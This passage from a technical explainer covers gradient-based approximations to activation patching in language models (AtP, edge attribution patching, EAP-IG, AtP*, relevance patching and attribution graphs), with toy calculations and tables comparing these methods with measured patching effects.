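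Heimersheim and Nanda call such a pair of components an OR gate, because either one is enough. An AND gate needs both, so the results are reversed. For y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with the same two prompts, corrupting x₁ lowers the output by 1, restoring only x₁ has no effect, and IG again gives 0.5. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss every component of one kind of gate.

Backup heads make OR gates a practical concern. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 3 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.9. Nanda expects AtP to give redundant heads large scores, possibly with the wrong sign, because a linear estimate doesn't capture how the heads' responses cancel out over the full change. He sees this as partly an advantage, since it draws attention to heads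 that would look unimportant under a single patch.

### Earlier uses of the formula

Researchers had multiplied gradients by activations for years before Nanda's work, often to make networks smaller. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, wanted to know which feature maps of an image classifier they could remove with the least harm. They estimated the change in the training error from setting a map to zero as

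|activation × gradient|

summed over the map's cells before taking the absolute value and then averaged over examples. This is the size of the AtP estimate with zero as the replacement value.

They compared the estimate with the measured effect of removing each of the 4,224 feature maps in a VGG-16 network they had trained to recognise bird species. Within layers, the average rank correlation between estimate and measurement was 0.73, compared with 0.56 for a map's mean activation and 0.27 for the size of its weights. Across all layers together, the estimate's correlation was only 0.14, but rescaling each layer's scores raised it to 0.73.

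In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied the same formula to the attention heads of a translation model and BERT. By removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could discard 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss of performance. This order worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. However, a head that is dispensable while all the others are present may become important once many of them are gone, so neither the formula nor the single-head measurement directly captures the effect of removing a large group. The better result therefore doesn't mean that the formula's estimate was more accurate than the measurement it approximates.

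In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced conductance, which extends IG to internal neurons. They switched off one filter at a time on 100 photographs and measured the drop in the class score. The correlation with this drop was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient × activation.

We would expect this from the toy function, since switching off one filter measures the effect of noising it, which conductance isn't designed to measure. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test favours gradient × activation. Conductance did better when they used the scores to pick filters as inputs to new classifiers. With five filters, the classifiers were right 69% of the time using conductance's scores, compared with 57% using those from gradient × activation.

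Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that conductance equals IG along the path that a layer's activations take as the input moves away from its baseline. They also tested the gradient multiplied by the difference from a reference activation, which is the AtP formula without the name. Their network classified handwritten digits, and the reference was a black image. In each of two layers, they reset the 10% of neurons that differed most from their reference values and compared the change in output with the change each method predicted.

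| Method | Average error, first layer | Average error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference | 457 | 255 | 14 seconds |
| IG for neurons, 10 steps | 458 | 256 | 564 seconds |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422 | 146 | 15 seconds |

The simple product predicted the changes as well as IG did and took a fortieth of the time. The researchers still advised against using it in most cases because of saturation, and they did not expect it to do as well in other settings.

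Nanda used the formula to approximate patching between two matched prompts. The baseline then differs from the input in one chosen detail, rather than in almost everything, as a zero baseline or a black image would.

### How accurate is it on GPT-2 small?

Nanda ran both AtP and activation patching on the IOI task and plotted the two sets of results against each other.

| Activation | Agreement with patching |
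|---|---|
| Outputs of attention layers and single heads | Good |
| Queries, keys, values and attention weights | Good |
| Outputs of MLP layers after the first | Good |
| Output of the first MLP layer | Poor |
| Residual stream | Poor |

The scores for heads were accurate enough to recover the broad outline of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. Nanda attributes the failures mainly to the size of the change. A linear estimate works best for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large one. Replacing one head's output is usually a small change because that output is a small part of the stream.

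Layer normalisation makes the problem worse because it rescales the stream nonlinearly. In a simplified example, the stream is a vector of two numbers, (1, 0) in the corrupted run and (0, 1) in the clean run. The model divides both numbers by the vector's length (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the metric is the second result minus the first. Replacing the whole stream raises the metric by 2, from −1 to 1. The gradient in the corrupted run is (0, 1), so AtP predicts a rise of only 1. If a single component instead adds (0, 0.1) to the corrupted stream, the metric rises by 0.104 and AtP predicts 0.1.

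This can spoil the estimate even near the end of the network, where little computation remains. Nanda had expected almost perfect results there because, apart from the rescaling, the logits are nearly a linear function of the stream.

Attribution patching probably fails at the first MLP layer for another reason. Nanda suggests that in GPT-2 small this layer acts as an extension of the embedding, so its output mostly represents which token is present. The model has learned to handle a limited set of tokens, and its response to one of them may be a poor guide to how it responds to a gradual change towards another.

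These plots cover one task and one small model. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured AtP's errors on 14 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they took the five components with the largest measured effects and divided AtP's average error on them by the range of all measured effects.

| Task | Number of models | Error |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 15% to 22% |
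| Completing a span of years with a later year | 4 | 7% to 44% |
| Recalling a fact | 5 | 42% to 69% |

The error for GPT-2 small on IOI was 18%, which supports Nanda's favourable result for heads. The much larger errors for factual recall don't necessarily mean that AtP is unsuited to that task, because Zhang and Wang may have made a cruder change to the prompts than a careful researcher would choose. They swapped names for IOI, but replaced a token with a random one for the other two tasks.

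A few components can account for most of AtP's error. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), the four worst components in GPT-2 made up 80% of it. AtP's accuracy also varies between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares AtP with activation patching in two models that control robots. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, AtP predicted its largest positive effect for a change in the direction named in the instruction, but patching showed a negative effect.

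### Why use it to generate hypotheses?

Nanda recommends AtP for exploration. It can quickly narrow thousands of components down to a short list, but a more rigorous experiment should then confirm the role of each component on it. The simplest check is to patch the components with the highest scores. Kramár and colleagues patch components one at a time, in descending order of the magnitude of their AtP scores. Checking the top 100 takes 100 extra runs, whatever the size of the model.

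Exploration doesn't require a corrupted prompt. Nanda also multiplied each attention weight in the clean run by its gradient, which is gradient × input with a baseline of zero. The largest products pointed to many of the important heads and showed which tokens they connected. However, without a matched prompt to cancel out what the two prompts share, the scores seemed to include heads that only help the model predict that a name should come next.

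AtP also suits exploration because it treats each component separately. If an effect appears only when two activations change together, neither will get a high score in the corrupted run, as with the AND gate. Patching one activation at a time misses such effects too. Nanda argues that AtP mostly fails where activation patching also fails, and that this particular problem can be avoided by patching in one of the two activations first and then computing new scores for the rest.

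Nanda considers false negatives much more serious than false positives in such a search, because a component with too low a score may never be patched, while one with too high a score wastes only a single run, which reveals the mistake. Zhang and Wang found a false negative on the IOI task. AtP recovered 95% of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects in GPT-2 small, but it underestimated one duplicate token head by a factor of 4.4. That head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by AtP score, so someone who checked only the top 20 scores would have missed it.

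## How does edge attribution build a circuit?

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the attribution patching (AtP) formula to score each connection between a model's components. Researchers use these scores to pick out a circuit, a subset of the components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. They then check the circuit by corrupting everything outside it and running the model again.

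### Nodes and edges

The components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, are the nodes of a graph. Each node adds its output to the residual stream, so the input of a later node is the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones. An edge connects a sender, whose output is one term in this sum, to the receiver that takes the sum as input.

An attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so each earlier node has three edges to it. Counting the embedding as a node, GPT-2 small has 31,320 edges to heads, 1,014 to MLP layers and 157 to the logits. These add up to 32,491, the total that Hanna and colleagues give.

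Edge scores show how components work together, while node scores show only which components matter. When Nanda scored edges on indirect object identification (IOI), one S-inhibition head stood out. The heads that detect the repeated name affected its values, and it affected the queries of the name movers, which determine where the name movers attend.

To patch one edge, a researcher replaces the sender's output in the receiver's input and leaves it unchanged everywhere else. Testing every edge of GPT-2 small this way takes 32,491 forward passes for each pair of prompts, compared with 156 to test each head and MLP layer.

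### ACDC, a search by direct patching

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for important edges. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), begins at the output and works back towards the input:

1. Take a node and corrupt one of its incoming edges.
2. Run the model and compare its output probabilities with those of the intact model.
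3. If the difference has grown by less than a threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other edges, then move to the next earlier node.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

One test of ACDC used the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC was worse at finding negative heads, which lower the score of the right answer. On IOI, it found none of them with the logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only when the threshold was very small. The results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted activations.

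ACDC still needs a run of the model for every edge it tests, so the cost grows quickly with the size of the model.

### The EAP score

EAP replaces these runs with a first-order estimate. Let zᵤ be the sender's output on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one. Patching the edge changes the receiver's input by z′ᵤ − zᵤ. The estimated change in the metric M is therefore

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

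where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products.

The gradient at a receiver's input is the same for every sender, because the input is a plain sum and a small change to it has the same effect on the metric whichever sender it comes from. The same three passes as for AtP therefore give every sender's difference and the gradient at every receiver's input. A single matrix multiplication can then combine these differences and gradients for every sender-receiver pair.

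Suppose corrupting the prompt changes a head's output by (−1, 2), and only two later nodes read that output.

| Receiver | Gradient at its input | Score of the edge |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 |
| Second | (0, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| Both together | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.3 |

The last row is the head's ordinary AtP score, which is small because the two effects have opposite signs. Only the edge scores show that the head has a larger effect on each receiver.

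Nanda sketched this method as an extension of attribution patching, taking the gradient in the corrupted run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) named it EAP in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and tested it with the gradient from the clean run.

### From scores to a circuit

The full procedure, as Hanna and colleagues carry it out, has five steps:

1. Score every edge on many pairs of prompts and average the scores.
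2. Select n edges.
3. Remove any node that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and repeat until none is left.
4. Run the model on the clean prompts, but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run.
5. Compare the metric with that of the whole model.

The simplest way to select edges is to take the n with the largest absolute scores. Absolute scores keep the edges that work against the right answer, which are also part of how the model behaves. But the top edges may not connect. Suppose a tiny model has two nodes, A and D, between its input and its output:

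| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| Input → D | 0.9 |
| Input → A | 0.8 |
| A → output | 0.3 |
| D → output | 0.05 |

Neither of the top two edges reaches the output, so step 3 deletes them and leaves an empty circuit. Hanna and colleagues avoid this with a greedy search that starts from the output. At each step, it adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. Here it picks A → output and then input → A, which form a complete path. The search can leave nodes without inputs, so pruning is still necessary.

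Step 5 gives the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the metric with only the circuit intact, and b and b′ are the whole model's metric on the clean and corrupted prompts, respectively. On IOI, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.80 on the clean prompts and 0.03 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.0 therefore has a faithfulness of 2.97/3.77, or 79%.

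The percentage depends on the choice of corrupted prompts, because their average metric counts as 0% and the clean prompts' average counts as 100%. In a test of gender bias, the model completes sentences such as "The nurse said that" with a pronoun, and the corrupted prompts replace "nurse" with "man". The metric is the logit of the stereotyped pronoun minus the logit of the other pronoun, which averages 0.88 on the clean prompts and −3.22 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with no preference between the pronouns would have a metric of 0 and score 3.22/4.10, which is also 79%.

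### Does EAP find the known circuits?

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand. For circuits of every size, they measured how many of the known edges each method included and how many other edges it included by mistake. EAP did best on IOI and Greater-Than. ACDC with KL divergence did better than EAP on Docstring, in which a small four-layer model has to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function.

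The Docstring model is small enough that the researchers could also patch every edge and check the EAP scores directly. The match was weak. A straight-line fit to the scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.53, so EAP tended to make effects look about twice as large as they were. For several of the worst edges, all of which came from the embeddings, the metric changed steeply at first and then levelled off as the researchers moved gradually from the clean to the corrupted value. EAP extrapolates from the initial slope, so it overestimates the effects of these edges.

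Such poor estimates can beat a method that measures the real effects partly because building a circuit requires only a ranking. If every score were twice its true value, the selected edges would be the same. Errors that differ between edges do less harm if the scores of important and unimportant edges are far apart, and on IOI they mostly were. The scores of edges in the known circuit had a standard deviation of 0.140, against 0.008 for the rest, and only six edges outside the circuit scored above 0.25 in absolute value. ACDC also has weaknesses, since each decision depends on the threshold and on the edges it has already removed.

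The known circuits are also an imperfect standard. The IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues expect such circuits to contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

On Docstring, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges gave better results than EAP alone.

### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient between two prompts

A good ranking is no help if an essential edge gets a score of zero. This can happen when the metric is saturated on the clean prompt. Take

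y = min(a, 1)

and let a be 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting a lowers y from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at a = 2 is zero, and so is the EAP score.

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, borrows the path averaging of integrated gradients. With five steps from the corrupted to the clean value, the points and gradients are:

| a | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
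|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.4, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives −0.8, much closer to the true effect.

In a language model, EAP-IG blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions. It runs the model on each blend, backpropagates from the metric, and averages the gradients at every receiver's input. It then multiplies these averages by the differences in the senders' activations between the two prompts, the same differences EAP uses. Five blends take five forward and backward passes, however many edges the model has.

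Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead interpolate each activation between its two values while the prompt stays clean. This is closer to the patching experiment, which also changes one activation at a time. But changing an early activation alters the later ones, so the two can't be interpolated in the same run. The method therefore needs a separate set of runs for each stage of the model, and deeper models require more computation.

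Interpolating one activation and interpolating between whole prompts can give redundant edges different scores. Suppose two edges carry the values x₁ and x₂ in the saturated function from earlier sections, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and both values fall from 1 to 0 when the prompt is corrupted. Corrupting either edge alone has no effect, so patching, EAP and interpolating one activation all give both edges a score of 0. A circuit built from these scores could leave out both edges, and its output would fall from 1 to 0. If blending the prompts lowers both values together at a steady rate, five steps give each edge a score of −0.4. This is a worse estimate of the effect of patching one edge, but it makes the circuit more likely to include both. In practice the advantage may be small, because the two kinds of interpolation produced about equally faithful circuits in Hanna and colleagues' tests.

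EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as the metric, which works for any task without a list of right and wrong answers. EAP can't use it because it takes gradients in the clean run, where the model's output is identical to the output it is compared with. The divergence is then at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero. EAP-IG takes gradients at the blended prompts, where the outputs differ and the gradients are generally not zero.

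### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 when no smaller circuit was faithful. They aimed to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1% to 2% of its edges. They also built circuits from measured patching effects, to see how well the same procedure works without approximation error in the scores.

| Task | What the model has to produce | Faithfulness of the circuits |
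|---|---|---|
| IOI | The name that occurs only once | EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6; patching soon passed 0.8 |
| Gender bias | A pronoun after a profession | EAP and EAP-IG trailed patching up to 500 edges, but passed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | A later year | EAP-IG led EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital–country | The country of a given capital | EAP-IG led EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
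| Subject–verb agreement | A singular or plural verb | EAP failed completely below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy | The category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds | At 2,000 edges, EAP reached about half and EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task, and the same held in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. EAP failed on subject–verb agreement partly because it gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. Many of the heads EAP selected had no inputs left, so pruning removed them, and at 100 and 200 edges it removed the whole circuit.

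The EAP-IG circuit's perfect score on hypernymy calls for some caution, since the circuits built from measured effects did not reach it. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have done so well because it left out heads that count against the right answer.

EAP-IG generally agreed better than EAP with patching about the 50 or so most important edges. Its scores also correlated more strongly with the measured effects, at above 0.8 on every task. Its average error was about as large as EAP's, so the improvement did not come from more accurate estimates of individual effects. Its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with patching than EAP's did, but the order of the thousands of less important edges hardly matters for a small circuit.

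Even three steps were enough, far fewer than integrated gradients usually need on images. Hanna and colleagues suggest that a good ranking doesn't require an accurate integral, and that matched prompts are closer together than a photograph and a black image. Averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts worked about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. For y = min(a, 1), this average is 0.5, which gives a score of exactly −1.

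EAP-IG has since become a common choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for a large-scale comparison because it can score all components at once. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) combines it with greedy selection to study refusals, treating each layer's attention heads as a single node.

### Overlap with a known circuit is not faithfulness

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how much of a known circuit it recovered. Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can pass this test and still not work. They took the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the known circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The corresponding Greater-Than circuit reached 51%.

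A circuit can fail this way because its parts depend on one another. If the edge that brings in the input is missing, every later node on that path receives corrupted information, but the number of shared nodes barely changes.

Comparing circuits for different tasks revealed the same problem. The circuits for hypernymy and capital–country shared 58% of their combined nodes. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital–country task, but the capital–country circuit had only 0.20 on hypernymy, and one overlap figure can't predict both results. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86 for nodes), but mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. When the overlap is intermediate, one has to run a circuit on the other task to measure how faithful it is.

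A circuit is faithful if its selected edges are enough to reproduce the metric on these prompts. It may still leave out parts of the mechanism the model uses, such as a helpful head and a harmful one whose effects cancel.

### The same edge at different positions

EAP normally sums an edge's scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this can distort the ranking in two ways. An edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of 0, and an edge with a small effect at many tokens can rank above one with a large effect at a single token.

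To measure the cancellation on IOI, they ranked the edges twice, once by adding the signed scores over positions and once by adding their absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17% between the two rankings, compared with 4% between rankings made by the same method from different samples of prompts.

A position-aware version of edge attribution gives each edge a separate score at each token. It also adds edges between tokens, because a head at one token reads keys and values from earlier ones. To score such an edge, it computes how the head's output would change if a single query, key or value were corrupted, and multiplies this change by the gradient at the head's output. On the Greater-Than task, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits without positions and were just as faithful. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit without positions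 has to include each edge at every token.

Averaging over prompts is harder when they differ in length, because the fifth token may be a verb in one and part of a name in another. Haklay and colleagues divide prompts into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. Language models can produce these labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels.

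### Sparse feature circuits

A circuit of heads and MLP layers can be hard to interpret because each component may do several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues use smaller nodes, which they get from sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to write an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant. Most of the fᵢ are zero on any given token. The error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

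Putting this sum into the model leaves its output unchanged but turns every feature into a node that one can score. By the chain rule, the AtP score of feature i is

(f′ᵢ − fᵢ) × (vᵢ · ∂M/∂x)

If vᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (1, 0.5), the second factor is their dot product, 1. A feature that falls from 3 to 1 then gets a score of −2. Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten interpolated values instead of taking it at a single value. To score an edge between two features, they multiply the change in the first feature by its effect on the second and by the second's effect on the metric. They also include the error terms as nodes, so the circuit shows how much of the behaviour the features don't explain.

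The researchers tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 nodes to account for half when each node was a single neuron. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair, because one error node can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The faithfulness measure also left out the first two layers, whose features tend to respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences.

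People rated how easy the features in these circuits were to interpret at 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for neurons. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", one circuit of 86 nodes contains features that detect whether the subject is singular, detect the start of the inserted clause, and promote the matching verb. The circuit is small enough to read and clearly shows a possible mechanism, but its faithfulness is only 0.21, so it leaves out most of the behaviour.

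Feature circuits can also help reduce a classifier's bias. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then looked through the circuit and switched off the features that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, accuracy at naming the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. The person had to recognise the unwanted features but did not need balanced data to measure the bias beforehand.

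### Attribution graphs

All the edge methods above work best with a matched corrupted prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that such prompts are feasible for tasks with a fixed template, like IOI, but much harder to make for natural text or multi-step behaviour. Marks and colleagues use zero as the baseline when they have no second prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also use a zero baseline in *Circuit Tracing*, but they first change the model so that the products are exact.

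The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, replace the MLP layers with a transcoder, a network they train to imitate the layers' outputs using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. For a given prompt, they then make three adjustments:

- They freeze the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt.
- They freeze the divisors in the normalisation layers.
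- They add a constant wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, so that the final output matches exactly.

With these parts fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of the activities of earlier features, plus terms for the embeddings and the errors. The edge from feature s to feature t is

(activity of s) × (derivative of t's input with respect to s)

This is gradient × input, which is exact here because the function is linear, as in the example of the investor's capital. If a feature's input is 2a + 3b, with a = 1 and b = 2, the edges are 2 and 6, which add up to the input of 8.

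The resulting attribution graph describes a single prompt. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes from the word to features that promote its first letter, and then to features that promote "DAG". Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graphs. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that makes such graphs for models with downloadable weights.

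The graph does not show why the heads attended where they did, and neither do the versions of layer-wise relevance propagation that hold the attention weights constant. "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention. For IOI, the method would leave out the step in which S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend.

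The graph is also exact only for the modified model. Without the prompt-specific corrections, the transcoder's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of a set of test prompts. To check the mechanisms, the researchers changed features in the original model and compared the results with the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after a change, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

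## When is the gradient estimate wrong, and what corrects it?

Attribution patching (AtP) assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate as one activation moves from its old value to its new one, so the estimate is wrong when that rate changes along the way. Some corrections exactly compute a step that the gradient approximates poorly, some alter the backward pass, and others add a term for curvature or use the results of a few real patching experiments.

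### Saturated attention

If one token's score in an attention head is much higher than the others, the softmax gives that token a weight close to 1, and a small change in the score barely changes the weight.

Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, and on the clean prompt the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's, which gives the first token a weight of 0.998. If the corrupted query makes the first token's score 2 lower than the second's, its weight drops to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The score difference has changed by −8, and the slope of the weight at the clean value is 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, about 45 times too small.

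Kramár and colleagues found such errors in Pythia-12B, the largest of the openly available Pythia language models. They used a clean prompt about which country Barcelona is in and a corrupted prompt about Beijing. AtP ranked many queries and keys low even though their measured effects were large. Replacing these queries and keys often changed the attention weights greatly.

Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax. For a query, it combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, works out the new attention weights, and uses a gradient only from there on:

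score = (patched weights − clean weights) · ∂M/∂(weights)

If the metric M in the example rises by 2 per unit of weight on the first token, plain AtP gives −0.04 and the corrected score is −1.76.

Keys are harder to correct because each one affects the attention weights for every later token. If the softmax were repeated for each key, the computation would grow with the cube of the prompt's length. However, changing one key's score leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged, so rescaling them gives the new weights, and the computation grows only with the square. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

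### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read what it wrote. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If an estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP* disrupts the cancellation with a step called GradDrop. It blocks the gradient through one layer's output, computes every AtP score, and repeats this for each of the model's L layers. If s₁ is a component's score with layer 1 blocked, and so on, the combined score is

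(|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |s_L|) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

If a model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives 1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The combined score is (1 + 0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.1. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the component no longer ranks near the bottom.

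Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop recovered most clearly. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation was between indirect paths.

### What AtP* achieved on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how much computation each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, counting both the estimates and the patching runs to confirm them. AtP needed less than patching components in random order, in random subsets or in blocks, and AtP* usually found the hardest cases with even less. Most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the softmax. AtP worked almost as well on two unrelated passages of ordinary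 text as on carefully matched prompts.

GradDrop takes more compute than the softmax step, with one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. It is also less useful over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on the next. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax step for attention and plain AtP for neurons. Their tests check only how components are ranked, so they don't show how close the scores are to the true effects.

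Any ranking can miss an important component, so they also propose a check that patches random subsets of the components outside the short list. If subsets with a certain head change the metric by −0.52 on average and subsets without it by −0.50, the head's estimated effect is −0.02. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, with 99% confidence for example, on the size of the effect of any component outside the top 1,024.

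The check assumes that the components' effects are roughly additive. Suppose two components form an AND gate, so that corrupting either one lowers the output by 1 and corrupting both also lowers it by 1. If each subset contains a tenth of all components, the check estimates −0.9 for each instead of −1. The bias is small here, but it grows with the number of interactions and the size of the subsets.

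### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP):

score = (change in activation) · ρ

Here ρ is the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same three passes as AtP but applies some of LRP's transformer rules in the backward pass.

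One of these rules holds the divisor in a normalisation layer constant. In an earlier example, replacing a stream of (1, 0) with (0, 1) raised the metric by 2, but AtP predicted only 1. With the divisor held at 1, the modified gradient is (−1, 1) and the prediction is 2. This prediction is exact because the two vectors have the same length, so the divisor doesn't change. If the new stream were (0, 2), the rule would predict 3, but the true effect would still be 2. Nanda had already recommended holding the divisor constant, and Kramár and colleagues expect it to help most with the residual stream, where old and new values often have similar lengths but different directions.

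Another rule replaces the slope of an activation function with the function's output divided by its input. For GELU, moving the input from −2 to 1 raises the output by 0.89. The slope at −2 is −0.09, so AtP predicts a change of −0.26. The ratio at −2 is 0.02, so the new rule predicts 0.07, which has the right sign but is still far too small.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared AtP and RelP with activation patching on 100 prompts for indirect object identification (IOI). The table gives each method's correlation with the effects measured by patching, with AtP first.

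| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP improves greatly on AtP for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had found AtP unreliable. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956. Attention outputs gained little in most models, mainly because AtP was already good there. On Qwen2-7B, RelP is better than AtP but still not dependable. The experiments used no special rule for attention, so RelP in this form doesn't correct the error from a saturated softmax. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee the right magnitudes, since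 estimates that were all double the true values would have a correlation of 1.

They also built sparse feature circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients (IG) with ten steps, but needed only one backward pass. For circuits of single neurons, RelP did somewhat better. This is good evidence that RelP can choose components well with little compute, though it comes from one small model and one task.

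### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in an activation and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the metric, the corrected estimate is

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

If M(a) = a² and a moves from 1 to 0, then δ = −1. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate of the change in M is 2 × (−1) = −2. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order correction adds ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, which brings the estimate to the true change, −1.

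The Hessian-vector product Hδ can be computed without building all of H, which has n² entries for n activations. The calculation takes the dot product of the gradient and δ, which is a single number, and differentiates that number once more. In Zhang and Wang's timings, the correction took a little under three times as long as AtP.

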